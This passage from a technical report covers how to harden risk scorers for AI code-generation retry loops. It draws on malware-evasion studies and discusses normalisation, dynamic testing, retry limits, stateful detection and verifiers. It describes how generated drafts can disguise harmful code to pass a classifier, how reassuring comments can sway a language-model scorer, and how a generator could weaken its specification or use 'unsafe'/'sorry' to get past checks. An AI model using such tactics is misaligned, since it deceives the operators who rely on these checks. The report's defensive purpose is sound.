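Gimenez and colleagues separated the effect of monotone scoring from that of the features. They ran eight automatic attacks, with up to a minute for each, on 200 malicious Windows programs that each detector had caught. They compared the thousands of standard EMBER features with 40 features they had picked by hand because an attacker without the source code would find them hard to lower.

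| Detector | ROC AUC | Malware that no attack got through |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, EMBER features | 0.975 | 75% |
| Monotone trees, EMBER features | 0.927 | 73.5% |
| Decision trees, 40 hand-picked features | 0.923 | 99% |
| Monotone trees, 40 hand-picked features | 0.762 | 100% |
| Monotone trees, only EMBER features that known attacks never lowered | 0.867 | 100% |
| ERDALT, explained below | 0.930 | 96% |

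Monotone scoring alone did not help with the EMBER features, because many of them are proportions, such as how often a given character appears in a program's text, and a proportion falls when other material is added. Nearly all the improvement came from changing the features. With the hand-picked ones, even ordinary trees resisted attack 99% of the time, and guaranteeing resistance cut the ROC AUC from 0.923 to 0.762. Gimenez and colleagues preferred a detector without the guarantee, a random forest on the hand-picked features, which scored 0.946 and resisted attack 98.5% of the time.

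### Every robust scorer is monotone underneath

Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any detector that resists a set of changes is equivalent to a monotone scorer on suitably processed features. A simple version of the argument uses the detector's verdict as a new feature, with 0 for harmless and 1 for malicious. If no permitted change can turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one, no permitted change can lower this feature. A scorer that outputs the feature unchanged is monotone and gives the same verdicts as the original detector.

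Monotone scoring therefore doesn't have to reduce detection if somebody can find the right features. The proof doesn't provide them, because it starts from a robust detector, and perhaps nobody has one.

Their system ERDALT tries to learn such features from examples of attacks. Suppose an attack replaces one function that opens files with another that does the same job. The count of the first function falls, so it is useless to a monotone scorer, but the combined count of both stays the same. ERDALT learns such combinations and feeds them to a monotone network. Because it was trained on examples of attacks, 1,033 in all, it offers no guarantee against new ones. Some attacks still succeeded on 4% of the test programs.

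### Why the guarantee does not carry over to source code

Adding harmless material to malware does not make it harmless, so it makes sense that additions should never lower a malware score. But many security repairs are additions. The repaired upload function, for example, is the vulnerable one plus a check on the filename. If additions can never lower the score, it scores at least as high as the vulnerable one, so the loop can never accept the standard repair.

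A scorer could instead count unchecked routes from a visitor's input to a file. Adding a real check would lower the count, as it should, but adding something that only resembles a check might lower it too, and the guarantee would be lost.

A generator can also rewrite existing code. The 40 hand-picked features are hard to lower only for someone without the source code, and a code generator writes it. Suppose the permitted changes include every rewrite that preserves how a program behaves. Then for each rewrite there is another that undoes it. If no rewrite can lower a feature, none can raise it either, because undoing that rewrite would lower it. Such a feature must be the same for all programs that behave alike.

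A scorer that no rewrite could fool would have to score code by its behaviour alone. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can do this for all programs, unless it gives every program the same score. A useful scorer can only approximate this, either by removing differences in form before scoring the code or by running the code and recording what it does.

### Cleaning up code before scoring it

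Normalising code means converting it to a standard form before the scorer reads it. A normaliser can delete comments, apply one layout, rename variables in a fixed way, drop unused functions, and replace several ways of writing an operation with one. Any scorer with fixed rules then gives the same score to drafts that differ only in these respects.

Normalising source code is easier than normalising malware files, because standard tools can already parse and reformat it. Deleting comments is especially useful when the scorer is a language model, because reassuring text that never runs can reverse its verdict (section 4). Names and messages inside the code can contain similar reassurance, so a normaliser that deletes only comments won't remove all of it.

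Malware research offers only limited evidence on how much normalising helps. McFadden and colleagues tested one feature set that groups system functions that do similar jobs. When the practice detector matched the target, the learned search evaded detectors with this feature set 98.3% of the time, compared with 98.8% for the standard features. But grouping protects against replacing one function with an equivalent one, and the search only added code, so grouping was unlikely to help much.

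ERDALT's first layer combines features that attacks can exchange for one another, and it can discard fragile features. When Gimenez and colleagues added only this layer to an ordinary neural network, the share of malware that resisted every attack rose from 82% to 91%, and the ROC AUC rose from 0.916 to 0.943. Unlike monotone scoring, the layer improved both measures. But it had learned from examples of the same family of attacks, so the gain may be smaller against other kinds of attack.

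Normalising removes only the differences that the tool can identify as differences of form. It doesn't help when a draft solves the task by another method, or calls a library function whose effect the scorer can't identify, like the one in section 1. It also misses code that the program downloads or assembles while it runs, because that code isn't in the draft when the tool normalises it.

Mistakes by the normaliser can also hide harm. If it removes a function that it wrongly classifies as unused, that function isn't scored, but the user still receives it. One precaution is to score both the original and the normalised draft and require both to pass, though this causes more false alarms. Another is to deliver the normalised version after testing that it still works. The threshold also needs to be recalibrated, because a scorer trained on ordinary code may score code without comments or familiar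 names differently.

### Judging what the code does

Running a draft makes most differences in how it is written irrelevant. The dynamic test of the upload function in section 1 gives the same result however the function is written. A repair also improves the score under this test, but it may not under smoothing or monotone scoring of the text.

The main weakness is harm that the test doesn't trigger. Gimenez and colleagues note that malware can check whether it is running in a virtual machine or under observation, and behave well if so. Generated code can also look safe in a test without any such check, for example if a fault appears only with the live system's settings or data. In published tests, including those in *Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024), modified malware has also got past detectors that judge behaviour. Digregorio and colleagues add that the same malware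 can behave quite differently from one run to the next, so a single clean run is weak evidence.

Running code also takes more time and equipment than reading it, and an operator has to isolate the test machine in case the draft does damage. A loop can limit the extra time and equipment by running only the drafts that have passed the static scorer.

Monotone scoring fits behaviour better than it fits source code. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) applied it to logs of what a program does as it runs. Each new line in the log can raise the score but can't lower it, so padding the log with harmless activity doesn't help a malicious program. For the same reason, a monitor can stop the program as soon as the score crosses the threshold.

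The earlier problem with repairs largely disappears. Repairing the upload function adds lines to its source code but removes an event from its log, because the file no longer lands outside the folder. Removing that event can lower the score. Chistyakov and colleagues tested their models on malware, so it is unknown how much detection a monotone log scorer would lose on generated code.

A clean log doesn't rule out non-working code, so the loop still has to test that the function works.

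## Setting the rules for retries

Even a hardened scorer misses some harmful drafts, so the operator has to decide when another try is worth the risk and what to do with the task when it isn't.

### Whether to retry at all

Stopping after a rejection also has a downside, because somebody has to do the task by hand or go without. We can count that loss as 1 unit and the loss from a harmful delivery as *H* units. If a share *q* of the drafts that pass on the next try are harmful, delivering one causes an average loss of *q* × *H* units. Another try is worthwhile only if this is less than 1, so *q* must be below 1 ÷ *H*. Including computing costs would make the rule slightly stricter.

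If a harmful program is 20 times as bad as an undelivered task, the limit on *q* is 5%. The table uses this ratio with the illustrative mix from section 2, which has 9,900 easy tasks and 100 for which the generator writes no safe code.

| Drafts allowed | Tasks undelivered | Harmful programs delivered | Total cost (nearest hundred units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,399 | 136 | 4,100 |
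| 2 | 250 | 164 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 90 | 175 | 3,600 |
| 5 | 52 | 191 | 3,900 |
| No limit | 0 | 243 | 4,900 |

Allowing a second draft delivers 1,149 more tasks and 27 more harmful programs, which is worthwhile if each additional harmful program must be offset by at least 20 additional tasks. A third draft doesn't meet that standard, because it delivers only 160 more tasks and almost 12 more harmful programs.

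The best limit on drafts depends heavily on the ratio. At 10 to 1, it is three. At 50 to 1, it is one, so the loop stops if the classifier rejects the first draft. At 100 to 1, even drafts that pass on the first try are too risky because 1.6% of them are harmful, so a person should write or check all the code.

No formula gives the ratio. It makes sense to set it by type of task, because a script that renames photos and a page that takes payments need different ratios. The value of *q* should come from an audit. By the calculation in section 6, it takes 59 checks with no harm found to show that fewer than 5% of passes on a given attempt are harmful. An operator who hasn't checked that many third-attempt passes doesn't yet have the evidence to allow third attempts at a ratio of 20.

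### How many tries to allow

When tasks differ, *q* rises with each rejection, so the operator should stop at the first attempt where *q* exceeds 1 ÷ *H*. A low limit usually sacrifices little of the benefit of retrying. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) had seven models repair short Python programs using the error messages from failed tests. The first two of four repair rounds produced 76% to 95% of the total gain. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, solved 67.7% of MBPP tasks before any repairs, 89.5% after two rounds and 90.7% after four. The same tests guided the repairs and measured success, so some of the late gains may be faulty programs that passed the tests.

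Two studies of older models fit the decline with an exponential curve. *The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025) gives the effectiveness of attempt *t* as *E*₀ × e^(−λ*t*), where *E*₀ is the starting effectiveness and λ is the rate of decay. Effectiveness then halves every 0.69 ÷ λ attempts, which is about 0.9 attempts for Phi-4 and 1.5 for Qwen2.5-Coder. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4's repairs had almost no benefit by the third attempt, while a small Qwen model was still improving on the fifth, so it sets the limit at five. Easy problems leave the loop first, so effectiveness would fall across attempts even if the model's debugging skill stayed the same.

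Generating more drafts can also make results worse when a program picks the best one. Kadam found that as the number of drafts grew, both Gemma 4 models solved fewer HumanEval+ tasks, as measured by hidden tests.

A single limit for all tasks wastes information, because rejections are stronger evidence of a problem on some types of task than on others. In the illustrative mix, the scorer rejects 13% of drafts on easy tasks, and three rejections raise the chance that the generator can't write safe code from 1% to 74%. Suppose that on database tasks the scorer raises so many false alarms that it rejects 60% of drafts even when the task is easy. Three rejections there raise the same chance from 1% to only 3%. The operator can read the usual rejection rate for each type of task from the log and set a tighter limit where rejections are rare. The false alarms also make passes less reliable. If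 the scorer passes as many harmful drafts as before but fewer safe ones, the harmful share of passes on easy database tasks rises from 1.4% to about 3%.

The reasons for rejection matter as well as the number of rejections. Three alerts for three different faults look like progress if each fault is gone from the next draft. Getting the same alert three times suggests that the task requires something the rule forbids, and that further tries will mostly produce broken or disguised code. This was the case for the web servers in section 1, which had to accept outside connections.

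The retry count should also be per task, not per session. Otherwise, a developer who presses "regenerate" after the loop reaches its limit, or slightly rewords the request, resets the count to zero on a task that has already failed several times.

### A fresh draft or a revision

Fresh drafts are easier to reason about because the calculations for blind retries in sections 2 and 3 apply to them, but the generator needs some randomness to produce them. Arimbur ran every model at a temperature of zero, which always picks the most likely next word, so a fresh draft would normally repeat the rejected one.

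Revision can produce safe code that the generator would rarely write unprompted, and Arimbur found that its advantage over fresh drafts grows with the model's ability. But the result depends on what information the model has when it revises. Kadam also tested a method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own code without a tool's report. On two sets of hidden security tests with four models, choosing the best of four separate drafts beat this method in all eight comparisons, in four of them by more than the margin of error. Unlike an error message, self-criticism often gives the model no new information.

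The drawback of revision is that it may tailor drafts to the check. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, revised drafts that passed the visible tests failed hidden ones far more often than first drafts did (section 6).

A reasonable compromise is to revise once when an alert identifies a fault with a standard repair, and to start over if that fails. Adnan and Kuhn propose restarts that delete the conversation and give the model only the original problem. They argue that a model can get stuck improving an approach that doesn't work, and report that well-timed restarts can restore its effectiveness. A restart also helps when using a risk scorer, because it deletes whatever the conversation revealed about the scorer.

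### What to tell the generator

A generator can repair a draft when feedback explains why it failed. In one study that Kadam reviews, CodeQL's unedited output helped every model, while explanations written by a stronger model helped mainly models already good at following instructions. Vague feedback can be worse than none. In a study of program speed, CodeLlama-70B received only the total time and memory its programs used, and its revisions ran 52% slower. With measurements for each line, they ran about 10% faster. A risk score alone, like those totals, doesn't identify the fault.

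Withholding the same details makes honest repair harder and gives little protection, even though they show which parts of the code affect the score. McFadden and colleagues got most of their malware past unhardened detectors using only pass-or-fail answers (section 7).

It seems better for a retry message to describe the fault ("A visitor's filename can lead outside the uploads folder") than to cite the rule ("Rule 14 matched line 3"). The generator can use the description to work out what to fix. With the rule citation, it can find which line to reword to get past the classifier, and with the exact score it can see how close the rewording came. No study here compares these messages directly, so an operator who changes the message wording should compare held-out results before and after.

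Whatever feedback the loop gives the model, the operator should keep the results of at least one check out of it. If failing this held-out check triggers another draft, even when the model is told only "rejected", the check has become part of the loop and the operator needs a new one.

### Treating rejections as evidence

Many loops discard rejected drafts, although these are the best guide to what the passing draft should have fixed. The audit in Section 6 used them to tell disguise from repair, and a loop can automate part of that check. If a test input made the rejected upload function save a file outside its folder, the loop can run the same input on the draft that passed. If there is no such input, a reviewer can compare the two drafts and look for a change that removed the fault.

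Rejections also provide information about the generator. If the rejection rate for one type of task jumps after a model update, the new model may be writing riskier code, or safe code in a style the scorer doesn't recognise.

After repeated rejections, the task should go to a person, together with the request, all the drafts and the alerts. With a limit of two drafts, about 250 of 10,000 tasks in the illustrative mix go to review. The generator writes no safe code for about 77 of these, or 31%, compared with 1% of all tasks, so the limit directs reviewers to riskier tasks. In most of the others, a rejected draft was safe. The reviewer can deliver that draft and report the false alarm, which a loop that only retries cannot do.

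Malware analysts face a similar choice between accepting a verdict and asking for help. *EGAMA-RC* (Nti, 2026) describes a system that accepts a file's classification only if the evidence is strong, based on the classifier's confidence, disagreement between models, and how unfamiliar the file looks. Otherwise, it sends the file to further analysis or a person. Over three malware collections, it accepted 93.12% of classifications automatically, and 0.136% of those were wrong. The files did not change in response to earlier verdicts, as code in a retry loop does, so the error rate in a loop could be much higher. A loop would also need to count earlier rejections as a reason for review.

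### Watching the whole series

Malware defenders use the term "stateful detection" for keeping a record of what people submit to a classifier and looking for signs that somebody is searching for a way past it. The sequence of submissions may look suspicious even when each file looks ordinary. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) is an early proposal to detect the process of making an evasive input instead of the finished input.

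Real malware authors leave such traces. In 2015, the security researcher Graziano presented a search of more than 30 million files that a public malware-testing service had collected over six years. It turned up many cases in which authors had used the service while still developing their malware. Some files from sophisticated campaigns had reached the service months or years before a security company linked them to the campaign.

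The simplest stateful defences reject a submission that is too similar to an earlier one. Rashid and Such (2023) argue in *MalProtect* that similarity is a poor guide for malware, because a malware author can add a lot of harmless material between submissions. Their system also checks how many features a file shares with earlier ones, whether it has an unusual number of features, and how well an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary inputs, can reproduce it. A poor copy suggests an unusual file. Another model combines these signals into one decision.

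Rashid and Such tested MalProtect on two collections of Android apps and one of Windows programs. Attackers who saw only the verdicts evaded classifiers without a stateful defence more than 70% of the time on average. They still succeeded more than 60% of the time in most cases against three earlier stateful defences, but their success rate against MalProtect never exceeded about 18%. MalProtect detected an attack after two to seven submissions, depending on the collection. It kept a history of 10,000 submissions, took at most about 0.6 seconds to search it, and raised few extra false alarms. The autoencoder contributed most to its decisions.

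However, the experiments changed lists of features and not real programs, which can mislead, as section 4 showed. Rashid and Such also designed the attack meant to exploit full knowledge of their system, and past results in the field give reason for caution about such tests. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) raised attackers' success against four other stateful defences, one of them built for malware, from almost 0% to almost 100%. Their attacks worked because the defences' rejections revealed what they counted as similar.

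Detecting more attacks can also mean raising more false alarms, and Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive formal limits on this tradeoff in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. A security camera, for example, can trigger a false alarm because it submits thousands of nearly identical pictures. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, reduce false alarms by also checking whether each score depends on the ones before it, as happens when somebody uses each answer to choose the next submission. On images, their system detected up to 100% of attacks with a false alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier system. It also withstood the attack by Feng and colleagues.

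A coding loop would trigger most of these alarms by design. Genuine repair, like disguise, produces a series of similar drafts whose scores depend on earlier answers, so neither signal distinguishes the two. An operator can still use the history to choose which drafts to test more thoroughly, such as one whose score drops sharply even though it still contains the flagged operation.

### Checks that miss nothing for a stated property

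Everything so far assumes that the scorer misses some risky code. Some checks catch every violation of one precisely stated property. A proof checker accepts a program only if it comes with a complete proof that it meets its specification. A type system is a set of rules that a compiler uses to reject whole classes of errors. The Rust compiler, for example, rules out certain memory errors in code that isn't marked "unsafe".

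If the checker never misses a violation of the property, the formula in section 2 gives zero as the share of accepted code that violates it, whatever the pass rate. A draft accepted on the thousandth try is as safe in this respect as one accepted on the first, so a limit on tries only saves money. But by Rice's theorem (section 7), such a checker must reject some good programs or fail to reach a verdict on them.

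Counterexample-guided synthesis is the model for a loop of this kind. One component proposes a program, and a verifier tries to prove that the program satisfies the property for every possible input. If the program violates the property, the verifier returns an input that shows it, called a counterexample, and later proposals have to handle that input correctly. For the upload function, the property might be that every saved file ends up inside the uploads folder:

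1. The first proposal saves the file under whatever name the visitor gives. The verifier returns `../x`, which leads outside.
2. The second rejects names that begin with `../`. The verifier returns `a/../../x`, which goes into a subfolder and then up two levels.
3. The third works out the final location and rejects anything outside the folder. The verifier proves that this holds for every name, and the loop ends.

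A proposal that only made an exception for `../x` would still fail, because the verifier would find another input that breaks the property. A counterexample shows what the program does wrong, whereas a scanner's alert shows only the text that matched a rule, so a generator that fits its code to counterexamples gets closer to satisfying the property itself. However, the guarantee comes from the verifier's proof. SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, the system by Chen and colleagues in section 5, is named after this method, but its checks provide no such proof.

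Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* that a perfect verifier can greatly reduce the number of symbols generated if it can also check unfinished drafts. Suppose a generator picks each of *D* symbols by coin flip and only one sequence is valid. Finding that sequence takes an average of 2^*D* × *D* symbols if the verifier checks only finished sequences, and 2 × *D* if it checks after every symbol. For 20 symbols, that is about 21 million against 40. In experiments on writing Python test cases with a trained, and therefore imperfect, verifier, letting the generator erase its last few steps worked better than ordinary rejection.

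They also prove that checking step by step can change the mix of valid outputs. For example, if "1, 1" is the only invalid result of two coin flips, rejecting whole sequences leaves the other three equally likely. Checking each step makes "1, 0" come up half the time, because every sequence that starts with 1 must end in 0. The property holds in both cases, but with step-by-step checking, a fault it doesn't cover could become more common than the formula in section 2 predicts.

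The remaining risk lies in such faults. An upload function that keeps every file in its folder can still overwrite another visitor's file or accept a script that the web server will run. If a tenth of the drafts that satisfy the property have another fault, a blind loop delivers that fault a tenth of the time, however many drafts it rejects. A function that refuses every file also satisfies the property, so the specification or the tests must also require it to save legitimate files.

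Before the loop starts, the operator should choose the property the code must satisfy and prevent the generator from editing it, since weakening the specification is an easy way to pass. The operator should also prevent the generator from using built-in ways around the checks, such as Rust's `unsafe` keyword, which marks code the compiler can't fully check, and Lean's `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. Both are easy to search for automatically.

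### Limits on what the code can do

The operator can add protection that doesn't depend on recognising harmful code, by running the upload function under an account that can write only to the uploads folder. If a draft with the path-traversal fault passes the classifier, the operating system still blocks it from overwriting the configuration file, whether the code is plain or disguised and however many drafts it took.

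Other common limits block network connections except to listed addresses, cap memory and running time, and keep passwords and keys out of the program's reach. Someone other than the generator has to set these limits, in a place the delivered code can't change. Applying them while the loop tests its drafts also helps, because a program that needs more access then fails in testing rather than in use.

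These limits can't prevent harm that uses only the access the task requires. A program that must read customer records can leak them through any connection it is allowed to use, and the upload function can still replace one visitor's file with another's. Tasks that need broad access should therefore get fewer retries and more review.

Good limits on what the program can do also change the calculation at the start of this section. If they make a harmful delivery 10 times as bad as an undelivered task on average, instead of 20 times, the best maximum number of drafts in the example rises from two to three. When the system blocks an action that the program had no reason to attempt, the log entry may also help the operator find a draft that the scorer missed and add it to the collection of harmful survivors described in section 6.
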